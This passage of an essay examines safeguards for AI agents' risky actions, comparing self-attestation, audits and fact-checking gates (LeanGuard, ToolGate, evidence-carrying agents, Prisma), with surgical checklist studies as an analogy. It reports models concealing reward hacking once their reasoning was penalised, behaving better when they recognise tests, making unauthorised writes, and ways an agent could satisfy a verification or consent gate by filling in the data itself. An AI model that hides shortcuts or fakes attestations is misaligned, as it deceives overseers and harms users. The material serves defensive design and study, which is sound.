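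Honesty training may also carry over to new situations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became willing to admit hidden objectives.

Honesty is easier in a confession than in a declaration at a gate, because the model confesses after it has finished, when an admission has no downside. At an attestation gate, "I did not check" stops the action, so a developer who trained a model with such a gate would have to reward the admission separately and avoid penalizing the model for the delay.

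The evidence is also better for admissions than for reassurances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that verifying an AI's claim that "this is fine" is as hard as verifying its main output. An attestation gate lets an agent proceed based on this kind of claim. An auditor can quickly confirm that an agent never looked for a backup, but confirming that a backup is restorable may require restoring it.

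### Penalising the wrong text

A badly aimed penalty can make a model less open about what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less but didn't take fewer of them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report on a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking (getting the reward without properly doing the task) became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable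 run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

An earlier OpenAI paper found that models under enough training pressure learn to hide their intent in their reasoning, as Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

An operator could easily make the same mistake with a gate. If the operator trains the model against every transcript in which the agent wrote "I skipped the backup check", the model may learn to omit the sentence and still skip the check. The operator should instead penalize declarations that contradict the recorded tool calls. The harness writes that record, so the agent can't change it by rewording its declaration.

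### A penalty doesn't restore the data

The main objection to this approach is that a penalty comes too late for an irreversible action. Supporters reply that the threat of a penalty deters false declarations before the action is taken. A signer that expects to lose more from the penalty than it would gain by lying does the check, so there is no harm to undo. Developers can also penalise false declarations in advance, by catching thousands of them in test environments where a deletion destroys nothing of value. But this helps only if the model behaves the same way with real data, and OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better because of it.

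I think the reply is right about lies but weak on honest mistakes.

The agent that deleted live files through the junctions believed it was clearing a test copy, so a penalty for lying would not have deterred it. A heavy penalty for honest mistakes might make agents more careful, or it might make them refuse to sign for safe deletions, causing false blocks.

Tax offices audit a sample of returns because human auditors are expensive. Software can search every transcript, at very little cost, for evidence that the agent looked up a backup. It can usually do this before the deletion, when the result can still stop the agent. Audits and penalties make most sense for checks that are too slow or expensive to run every time, such as restoring a full backup or asking users whether they understood a price.

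## The case for gates that check the facts themselves

Oaths and audits are both meant to make the agent's declaration more reliable. Supporters of the third view would rather not depend on the declaration at all. The agent may propose a deletion or a refund, but nothing it writes can satisfy the condition for carrying out the action. If the condition is that a restorable backup exists, the gate queries the backup service.

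When a gate checks the facts itself, the agent's honesty and skill at checking no longer matter, at least for the facts the gate reads. In the deletion through the junctions, a gate that looked up each file's real location would have stopped the agent whether it was lying, careless or mistaken.

These gates shift the hard work to whoever builds them. The builder has to decide which facts matter and find a trustworthy source for them, and the facts must still be true when the action happens.

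### One refund, step by step

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete gate of this kind. LeanGuard sits between a language model and its tools and checks every call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs.

Suppose a shop's agent wants to refund $70 on an order for which the customer paid $100. The call goes through six steps:

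1. Interception. The agent writes an ordinary tool call, such as "refund $70 on order 5512". The software that hosts the agent catches the call before it reaches the payment system and treats everything in it as untrusted.
2. Reading the state. The gate takes a snapshot of the shop's own records, including who placed the order and how much the shop has already refunded. It labels the snapshot with a revision, a code computed from the records that the decision depends on. If one of those records changes, so does the code.
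3. Testing the precondition. The gate runs the policy's rules on the snapshot and on its own log of earlier events.
4. Tying the permission to these exact arguments. If the policy requires the customer's agreement, the host shows the customer the refund on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The customer's confirmation covers this order, this amount and this revision, and it works once.
5. Execution. Before sending the refund, the gate records that it is about to do so. If the connection then drops and nobody knows whether the money went out, the record stays in place, so the agent can't retry and pay twice.
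6. Testing the result. LeanGuard logs whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. A stricter gate would also read the order again, to confirm that the refunded total had risen by exactly $70.

The fourth step gets its answer from a human instead of the agent, which Supabase's cost confirmation doesn't do. The agent also can't use that answer for a larger refund or a second one.

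LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit marks an action as one that the agent may take, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules the action out. The gate combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no rule produced an error)

Suppose a rule allows refunds only on orders that are "not disputed", and the dispute field is missing from the record. LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error and refuses the refund, whereas a carelessly written program could treat it as "not disputed" and let the refund through.

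Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only when the written policy does. No proof of this kind could show that the policy is right. For their tests, a drafting aid based on a language model turned the shops' written policies into rules, which people then reviewed and corrected. If the drafting aid and the reviewers all missed a rule, the gate would allow the action it forbids, and the proof would still hold.

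### Preconditions and postconditions

Computer scientists have a compact way to write down what such a gate should test. The notation comes from a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare:

{P} action {Q}

P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The expression means that if P holds before the action, and the action finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For the refund:

- P: the order belongs to this customer, the customer has confirmed this refund, and the amount already refunded plus $70 is no more than the customer paid.
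- Q: the amount refunded has risen by exactly $70.

For the deletion of a database:

- P: a restorable backup of this database exists, and its owner has approved the deletion.
- Q: the database is gone, the backup is still restorable, and nothing else has changed.

The condition "nothing else has changed" is easy to leave out, and the deletion through the junctions violated it. Hoare meant his notation for proving in advance that a program is correct. Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will propose, so a gate tests P and Q each time the agent acts.

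*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each of an agent's tools a contract of this form and keeps a store of trusted facts. The agent can call a tool only if the store satisfies the tool's precondition, and the result enters the store only if it passes the postcondition.

On MCP-Universe, a set of tasks that use real software services, the contracts rejected 29.4% of the agents' calls. The precondition test stopped 17.6% before they ran, most often because the agent had invented a value or an ID. The postcondition test rejected the results of another 11.8%, about half of them because they were empty. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, average success on three kinds of task was 57.0% with both tests, 52.5% without the precondition test, and 46.2% without the postcondition test.

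For irreversible actions, the order of importance is probably the reverse. When a postcondition fails, ToolGate discards the result so the agent doesn't build on it. This works well when a search returns nothing, but discarding the result of a deletion doesn't restore the database. A failed postcondition can still limit the damage. If an agent is deleting ten databases in a row and the first deletion removes something it shouldn't have, the gate can stop the other nine.

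ToolGate also shows how a gate that checks facts can still end up relying on the agent's word. Liu and colleagues write that only verified tool results change the store, but elsewhere they list "intermediate reasoning outcomes" as part of its contents. If the agent's own conclusion that a backup exists can enter the store, that conclusion will be enough to satisfy the precondition. LeanGuard is safer because it takes a fresh snapshot of the real records for each call.

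### What counts as evidence

Some facts aren't in a database. An agent that pays invoices may have only a picture of a document, and a browser agent has only the page. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, propose "evidence-carrying agents" for these cases. They point out that a model that misreads a page can do as much harm as one that obeys a malicious instruction hidden there. If it mistakes a payment form for one from the user's bank, it will fill in the form without being told to.

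In this design, each type of action has a list of facts that must be established first. Before a click, for example, the named button must exist at that position, match the user's task and come from a safe source. The model that proposes the action "cannot also certify the fact that authorizes it", so separate programs examine the page's code, the text visible in the image, and the description that browsers provide for screen readers. They issue certificates recording what they found, where they found it, the confidence level of the finding, and whether the source is trusted. A simple program then compares the certificates with the list.

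This makes it possible to list the ways in which the gate can fail. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that an unsupported claim opens it:

P(unsupported claim opens the gate) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the probability that the list leaves out a fact that mattered, and δ_impl is the probability that a bug lets the action bypass the gate. Each ε_p is the probability that the checkers confirm a particular unsupported fact, and the sum covers all such facts on the list. The formula has no term for the agent's tendency to lie. Suppose an action depends on two unsupported facts, and the checkers wrongly confirm each of them 1% of the time. If the list is incomplete 2% of the time and bugs add another 0.5%, the limit is 4.5%.

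Incomplete lists may well be the largest source of error in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write the lists for 12 new tools, and it found only 46% of the conditions that experts had specified, or 88% under looser matching. Further rounds of repair, ending with an expert's approval, raised coverage to 100%. The work still requires an expert, but it took them less than a minute per tool.

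The evidence for the design is promising but uneven. In 200 constructed tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and let all 60 harmless tasks finish. When the gate consulted only one of the checkers, 40% of the attacks that planted a false belief got through.

The researchers also replayed 7,488 recorded tasks. A version in which the model issued its own certificates let through every unsafe action, as if there had been no gate. Several other weakened versions also let through every unsafe action, while the full system, given certificates that the researchers assumed to be correct, let through none. The result for self-issued certificates fits the case against self-attestation, but results this clean mostly reflect how the researchers set up the replay.

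Asking a second model doesn't seem to be a good substitute. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each action was safe, it approved about 99% of the unsafe ones. The best of four improved versions still approved 79%. An independent program can be misled too, especially if it relies on material the agent wrote.

### Blocked calls and lost work

A gate can stop every harmful action by refusing everything, so the amount of legitimate work it blocks matters as much as the harm it prevents. Sankar and colleagues measured both on τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. They used five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

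Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of about 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate returned only a message that it had not executed the call. When the message also included the failed rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be chance.

The explanation helped agents recover. They later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. They also made fewer calls that the gate was bound to refuse again.

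A verified-precondition gate can safely report why it refused an action. If it reports that no backup exists, the agent can get through only by making one or finding someone who can, so the refusal works as a forcing function in Norman's strict sense. An attestation gate can't safely give the same help, because an agent that learns which field is empty can fill it in whether or not a backup exists.

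Some of the refusals were probably false blocks. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, 164 broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the companies' own policies. Another 72 failed because of faults in the software that connected LeanGuard to the test.

LeanGuard reduced success on harmless tasks much more on DTap, a test of whether attackers can talk agents into harmful actions. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything. The harmless telecom tasks rarely required changes, and success on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks in telecom fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The telecom result is good evidence that the gate can block attacks without disturbing tasks that only read data, but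 it doesn't show how well the gate separates good changes from bad ones.

The gate also has to run where it can check an action's effects. In DTap's attacks, 13% of the calls that LeanGuard stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't determine, such as general shell commands, so it refused them. The junctions pose the same problem, because the tool call was only a request to run the agent's cleanup script. To detect that the script would reach live files, the gate would have had to check each deletion as the script made it.

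### A rule on the tool and a rule in the plan

An experiment at Singapore Management University shows how much it matters where the designer puts a rule. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) had agents work as customer-service staff at a simulated bank. The bank comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a set of 97 tasks in which agents work from about 700 documents on the bank's products and procedures. Another model plays the customer.

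The bank's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before using their records. Lim and colleagues counted a write (a call that changes something) as unauthorised if it came before the agent had successfully called a tool named log_verification. They tried four ways of getting agents to follow the rule:

- The baseline agent had only the bank's policy in its instructions.
- The skill-file agent also had three documents describing the bank's procedures, how to conduct the conversation and how to search for information.
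- The phase-gated agent moved through fixed stages, such as verification, planning and execution. Ordinary code chose the stage and sent the agent back to verification if it reached execution too early.
- The tool-gated agent worked like the baseline, except that code intercepted any write that came before log_verification and told the agent to verify first.

They tested all four on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, giving the agent the documents it needed for each task:

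| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| Skill files | 5.4% | 0.484 | $0.0118 |
| Phase gate | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Tool gate | 0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

The tool gate let through none of the 467 writes that Lim and colleagues checked. The phase gate did no better than the baseline and cut task success by more than half. Its code tested whether the agent was in the right stage but sometimes got the stage wrong, and nothing then stopped a write. Its limits on which tools the agent could use at each stage also interfered with legitimate work.

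Any correctly written gate of this kind would produce that zero, so the more useful finding is that the gate didn't reduce task success. The difference between 0.490 and 0.462 is well within the noise, because each agent attempted each task only once.

The test was also easy, because the baseline agent broke the rule in only about 4 of its 93 completed tasks and the gate seldom had to intervene. Lim and colleagues did not report results for the tool gate on a model that broke the rule often, where constant interruptions might have done more harm.

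It isn't clear why the cost more than doubled. Lim and colleagues attribute it to longer conversations when the agent has to verify first because of the gate. But if the gate was triggered on only about four tasks, each would have had to cost more than thirty times as much as usual to explain the increase, so something else about the run probably contributed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule far more often. The baseline agent made an unauthorised write in 41.7% of tasks. The skill files cut this to 15.6%, but task success also fell, from 0.250 (24 tasks) to 0.156 (15 tasks). The phase gate cut unauthorised writes slightly further, to 11.7%, but task success fell to 0.053.

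Written procedures can therefore change what an agent does, which gives some support to the first view, but the gain is unreliable. Lim and colleagues tested five models, both when the agent was given the right documents and when it had to search for them. The skill files significantly reduced unauthorised writes in three of the ten combinations of model and condition. In all three, the baseline agent broke the rule in more than 12% of tasks. When Haiku had to search, its rate of unauthorised writes fell from 12.5% to 1.0% with no loss of task success, although its baseline success rate was only 6%.

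These rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised writes in 32.0% of tasks when a weaker model played the customer, compared with 10.4% when a stronger one did. A company shouldn't expect the same percentages with real customers.

### What the bank's gate actually verifies

"Verification" in this experiment may be a weaker check than the word suggests. Under the bank's instructions, the agent looks up the customer's record and checks that the customer has correctly given two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. The agent then calls log_verification to log the result in the bank's records.

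The agent compares the customer's answers with the bank's record. Shi and colleagues describe log_verification as a logging tool, and their instructions don't mention the tool comparing anything. If it only records what the agent sends, an agent could copy the date of birth and email from the bank's record, log them as the customer's answers, and open the gate without asking the customer anything.

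The tool gate would then guarantee that a verification entry precedes every write, but not that the entry is true. That is useful against an agent that forgets. As a test of the customer's identity, it would still be an attestation gate, even though code enforces it without exception. Lim and colleagues reported zero writes made before an entry, which doesn't show how many customers the agents had properly identified.

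The bank could fix this by having the customer type the two details into a form that sends them straight to the verification tool. The tool would compare them with the record and report only whether they matched. The agent would never need to see the stored details before verification, so it would have nothing to copy.

### Prisma's changing safeguards

According to Prisma, its database tools have gone through several of these designs. Its migrate reset command deletes everything in a database and rebuilds the structure. The older safeguard was a warning about the data loss and a yes-or-no question. The "--force" flag skips the question, so the safeguard has the same weakness as Supabase's "--yes".

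In version 6.15, released in August 2025, Prisma made the command refuse to run if it detects signs that a coding agent is running it. The refusal message tells the agent to explain the danger to the user and ask for explicit consent. To proceed, the agent must rerun the command with the user's exact words in an environment variable (a named value that a program reads when it starts).

This is still an attestation gate, because the agent sets that variable itself and the command has no access to the conversation. It is better than the flag, because the agent has to read a warning about this specific action before it can continue.

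Prisma 8 adds checks that don't depend on the agent. The database stores a marker of its current state, and changes to its structure come with checks to run before and after. This has the form {P} change {Q}, where P is the condition required before the change, Q is the condition required after it, and both are checked against the database.

The new checks, however, test something different from the old one. They can establish that a database has the structure that a change requires, but a production database and a test copy often have the same structure, so a matching marker doesn't prove that the agent is connected to the right one. The checks also can't establish whether the database's owner wants to lose the data. To find that out, Prisma would need an answer that reaches the command without passing through the agent, as with the protocol's elicitation feature.

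### The gap between the check and the action

Even a perfect check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect, because the records can change after the gate reads them. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Suppose two agents each try to refund $70 on the same $100 order at the same moment. Both gates check the shop's records, which show no refunds so far, and correctly find that $70 is within the limit, so the shop pays out $140.

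The gap can also be much longer. Suppose an owner approves the deletion of an empty database on Friday afternoon, a customer loads their accounts into it over the weekend, and the agent starts the deletion on Monday morning. Nobody lied, and every check was accurate at the time.

One remedy is to make the action conditional on the revision. The gate sends "refund $70 if the order is still at revision 418" instead of "refund $70". The first refund moves the order to revision 419, so the payment system rejects the second. The second agent's gate then has to read the order again and finds that another $70 would exceed the limit. This works only if the payment system checks the revision and makes the refund in a single step. If it makes the refund a moment after the check, there is still a gap between them, though a shorter one.

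What the revision covers also matters. If it includes the parcel's location, the system will refuse a valid refund because the parcel has moved. Sankar and colleagues limit the revision to the state the authorisation depends on, which should avoid most of these false blocks.

Single-use permissions guard against repeated actions. Suppose a customer agrees to one $20 refund and the agent, unsure whether it went through, sends it again. Both refunds might be within the limit, so checking the amount wouldn't catch the second. LeanGuard treats the customer's confirmation as used once it sends the first refund, even if it gets no response. Occasionally that refund won't have gone through, and a person will have to sort it out.

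The most thorough remedy is to authorise the action at the moment it becomes permanent. Many databases can group a test and a change into a transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect. With suitable settings, no one else can alter the relevant records partway through. The designer puts every condition for the action inside the transaction, including whether the agent still has permission to act. If the owner approved a deletion on Friday but withdrew approval on Sunday, the deletion fails on Monday.

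A transaction usually covers only one system, but the precondition for a deletion often concerns two. The database and its backup are usually in different services, so a gate could confirm that the backup exists just before the backup service removes it as too old. To prevent this, the gate can place a hold on the backup so the service can't remove it, confirm that the backup is restorable, and only then delete the database. If the process crashes halfway, the company pays to store a backup it didn't need.

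## What surgical checklists show about ticking and doing

Surgical teams have used something close to a self-attestation gate since 2008, when the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist. Before the surgeon makes an incision, the team declares that it has made certain checks, and in many hospitals a nurse records this in the patient's chart. Researchers have studied how patients fared after hospitals adopted the checklist, and have watched operations to see whether the charts were accurate.

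### The three pauses

The original checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, describe three pauses:

- **Sign in**, before anaesthesia. At least the nurse and an anaesthesia professional take part. They confirm that the patient has verified their own identity, the procedure, the part of the body and their consent. They also cover allergies, breathing risks, likely blood loss and whether the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.
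- **Time out**, before the incision. Everyone in the room takes part, and the team confirms that all members have introduced themselves by name and role. The surgeon describes any critical steps, the expected length of the operation and the likely blood loss. The anaesthesia staff raise concerns about the patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment. The team also confirms that the patient received antibiotics within the past hour or doesn't need them.
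- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the room. The nurse reads out the name of the procedure and confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete and any specimen has the right label. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthesia professional then discuss the patient's recovery.

A surgical team can do these checks aloud without a form. The speakers address colleagues who can contradict them, and the patient supplies some of the answers. Several items also give colleagues information they need. If the surgeon warns of heavy bleeding, the anaesthetist can prepare for it, whether or not a nurse later ticks "blood loss discussed".

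So "checklist" can mean a conversation or the record of one. The record might still help patients if having to fill it in makes teams hold the conversation.

### What happened to patients

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Gawande, who described the metal tent over the scalpel, co-wrote the study. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

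They also tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. This is some of the best evidence that having to declare a check leads people to make it, although more than 40% of patients still didn't get all six measures.

The results at individual hospitals suggest more than one cause. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as expected if the checklist makes staff do something they used to forget. Another hospital already took all six measures for 94% of its patients, and that share didn't change, but its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication might explain that, or staff might have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

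The study had no comparison hospitals, and the checklist was not the only change. The researchers also visited each hospital and helped train the staff, and three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics.

A much larger test came from Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and either change could be due to chance.

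The data fit anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range includes a modest benefit but excludes a halving of deaths like the one Haynes and colleagues saw. Complications fell significantly at six Ontario hospitals and rose significantly at three. Urbach and colleagues suggest that hospitals where outcomes happened to improve are more likely to publish their results, which could make the checklist look better than it is.

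*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a Norwegian trial with a stronger design than either. The researchers introduced the checklist into five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. The specialties still waiting for the checklist showed whether outcomes were improving without it.

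The share of operations with complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% after the checklist was introduced. The second figure includes operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33% to 55% of the total. After adjusting for this, the researchers still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. But that estimate excludes the 820 operations in which the team had the checklist and didn't fully use it, and those operations may have been harder.

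Reported compliance is a poor guide to which of these programmes helped patients. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but there was no significant benefit. The nurses in Norway recorded full use in only 73% of operations, and complications there fell by more than a third.

### Fuller checklists and healthier patients

If the conversation is what helps, patients should do better when the team completes more of the checklist. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) looked for this pattern at a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues summarise the results as odds of death compared with the period before the checklist:

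| Checklist | Odds of death, relative to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Partly completed | 1.16 | 0.95 to 1.41 |
| Not completed | 1.57 | 1.31 to 1.89 |

Completing the form is associated with 77% lower odds of death, but may not account for the whole difference. In the last row, patients whose teams did not complete the checklist were more likely to die than patients had been before the hospital had one. The unused checklist is unlikely to have harmed them. More likely, teams tended to skip it for patients who were already in danger.

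An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a hospital does 8,000 planned operations, after which 0.5% of patients die, and 2,000 emergency operations, after which 5% die. Suppose also that the checklist has no effect on any patient. Teams complete it in 45% of planned operations but only 15% of emergencies, because emergency teams are in a hurry.

- With a complete checklist: 3,600 planned operations and 300 emergencies, with 18 + 15 = 33 deaths, or 0.85%.
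- Without one: 4,400 planned operations and 1,700 emergencies, with 22 + 85 = 107 deaths, or 1.75%.

A useless checklist can appear to halve the death rate if hurried teams are less likely to complete it and more likely to lose the patient. Researchers can adjust for whether an operation was an emergency, but less easily for everything else that makes a team hurry. Complications can also cause incomplete checklists, since a team whose patient is bleeding heavily may never get to the sign-out.

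Real hospitals show this pattern. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports that van Klei and colleagues noted poor compliance in urgent cases and with sicker patients. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) found that emergencies made up 18% of the operations where teams used all three parts of the checklist, and 45% of those where they used none.

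The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. An operator might find fewer accidents when agents fill in every field of a safety form. That could just be because agents complete the form on simple tasks and leave gaps when something has gone wrong.

### What staff recorded and what observers saw

Several studies have compared checklist records with what happened in the operating room, and Biffl and colleagues describe two of them. In a 2012 study by Levy and colleagues, the records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist in 100% of cases, but observers found that teams had skipped most of the individual items or had not done them as designed. In a British study of 294 operations, hospital audits put checklist use at 95%, but teams communicated all the information in only 55% of cases.

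In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. Biffl and colleagues had staff at ten hospitals observe operations without the surgical team's knowledge. In 854 observations, teams nearly always confirmed the patient and the procedure (95% to 99%). They introduced themselves in 30% of cases, discussed blood loss in 19% and the length of the operation in 16%.

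The gap between the figures doesn't measure false reporting, because the survey counted hospitals and the observers counted items. Some of the omissions were probably harmless. Biffl and colleagues point out that people who work together often have little need to introduce themselves. But the survey did not show how little of the conversation was taking place.

Compliance rates can include checklists that staff only partly completed. Fridrich and colleagues collected self-reported data on 8,622 operations at twelve Swiss hospitals and found average compliance of 91%. They counted a part of the checklist as used if staff had completed at least one item in it. On average, staff reported full completion in 81% of cases, though hospitals disagreed about what "partially" meant. They warn that high compliance rates can create a false sense of safety.

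Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, sent observers into the operating rooms at University Hospital Basel. In 72 time-outs, teams covered nearly every item 96% to 100% of the time. This shows that near-perfect figures can be true, although teams openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of the sessions and may have been more careful because they were being watched. Teams did the sign-out correctly in only 7 of 32 cases, mostly because a surgeon, nurse or anaesthetist had already left or was busy elsewhere.

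People are more likely to make a check when everyone it needs is present and nothing can proceed without them. The time-out happens while the surgeon is waiting to cut, but by the sign-out the work is over and the next patient may be waiting. An attestation gate before a deletion at least comes before the action, as the time-out does.

### Operating rooms on video

Video allows a closer comparison because researchers can match each box in the chart to what someone said in that operation. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, did this for 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen, using an OR Black Box, which records video, sound and equipment data in an operating room. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off in the electronic chart.

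According to the charts, teams completed 89% of the items. On the videos, they said 47% of them aloud at the right time. The gap varied greatly between items:

| Item | Said aloud (of 45) | Recorded in the chart (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time out | 45 | 45 |
| Part of the body, at sign in | 21 | 45 |
| Risk of aspiration, at sign in | 30 | 31 |
| Pulse oximeter working, at sign in | 1 | 36 |
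| Team introductions, at time out | 3 | 43 |
| Sterile surgical field, at time out | 0 | 40 |

At sign-in, nurses ticked the box for verifying the surgical site in all 45 operations, but someone had said the site aloud in only 21. Because the nurses ticked the box every time, a tick was no evidence that anyone had spoken, and its likelihood ratio was exactly 1.

The totals for aspiration (stomach contents getting into the lungs) are much closer. Teams discussed it 30 times and nurses recorded it 31 times, but often not in the same operations. The chart matched the video in only 26 of the 45 operations (58%). These totals imply that nurses ticked the box in 21 of the 30 operations where someone had raised the risk (70%) and in 10 of the 15 where nobody had (67%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 (0.70 ÷ 0.67). An auditor who compared only the totals would have judged the records accurate,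 even though a tick was almost no evidence that the team had discussed the risk for that patient.

The way nurses filled in the charts helps explain this. In 31 operations, they ticked nearly every sign-in item. In the other 14, most of the items they left blank belonged to the anaesthesia team. The ticks may have depended more on how each nurse handled the form than on what the team had said.

For many of these ticks, staff had done the check itself, which matters most to the patient, but had skipped the conversation or held it too early. Møller and colleagues report that staff had checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthesia machine but hadn't announced it. Staff also counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. Other checks were done but not ticked. Teams confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in in all 45 operations,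 but nurses recorded it in only 39.

Other ticks are harder to excuse. The charts recorded 42 sign-outs but the videos showed 36, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs didn't take place within the period the researchers allowed. The study covered a single operating room with mostly planned operations, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

A larger Belgian study, *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026), examined 212 blood-vessel procedures recorded in 2021 and 2022. *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study (Turley and Brindle, 2026), notes that here too, teams reported better compliance than the recordings showed. Teams using an electronic checklist covered fewer items than those using paper, though they communicated about equally well. More experienced surgeons were less likely to complete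 the checklist.

### Why the nurses ticked early

The comparisons show that charts can be wrong, but they don't explain why a conscientious nurse would tick a false box. Facey, Baxter and colleagues investigated this at a large Ontario teaching hospital in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024). They watched 51 operations over 185 hours and talked to nurses as they filled in the charts.

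During one operation, a researcher asked a nurse about the checklist while the team was still anesthetizing the patient. The nurse opened the form, and every box was already ticked, including those for events that were hours away. The nurse said that the team "always" ran the checklist and that the hospital had a goal of 100% for accurate chart completion.

Teams rarely held the debrief, the hospital's name for the sign-out. The nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", but when they showed the researchers the form, the debrief boxes were always ticked.

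Ticking early made sense given the hospital's system. All the stages were on one page of the electronic chart. To record the debrief honestly, a nurse would have had to go back to that page at the end of the operation, while trying to clear the room for the next patient. If a box stayed empty, the system sent an error report, sometimes three weeks later, to the nurse who had finished the chart, even if that nurse had not been present for the event. One nurse said that by then you don't remember what happened, so you always answer "yes". The nurse added that asking the surgeon wouldn't help, because the surgeon would say "of course we did".

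Nurses could answer "no", but the form highlighted the "yes" fields in red, and most nurses didn't see "no" as a realistic choice. One wrote in a survey that nurses could not complete the chart without a "yes", even if the team had skipped part of the checklist.

The hospital reported the resulting percentage to the province, which used it in funding decisions. Nobody audited the figure. Facey and colleagues show how a hospital could report figures near 100% without holding the conversations. They studied one hospital, years after Ontario's hospitals first reported such figures, so they can't show that those earlier figures were false.

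Much of this comes down to the design of the form, and a software gate can easily have the same faults.

The person who signed the checklist had not done the work. Surgeons generally led the checklist, and the nurses had no authority to make them complete it. Some nurses also avoided questioning surgeons who could be hostile. Supabase's cost confirmation has the same flaw, because the model confirms a decision that belongs to the user. The flaw can also arise when one agent delegates a backup check to another and then declares it done. The gate should require the declaration from whoever did the work or, better, check the record of the work.

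The form in effect accepted only "yes". If a chart needs a "yes" before anyone can close it, every closed chart will contain one, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1 however honest the nurses want to be. An agent facing a gate also needs something it can do after honestly answering "no", such as handing the task to a human.

The incentives also encouraged false ticks, which normally had no consequences, while a blank box led to an error report and perhaps a visit from the manager. Auditing even a few operations a month would have exposed the debriefs that were ticked off but never happened.

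Finally, the form accepted ticks for steps that had not happened yet. Software can reject a debrief tick entered before the incision without understanding surgery. Similarly, a harness can reject the declaration "I tested the backup" if the transcript contains no test.

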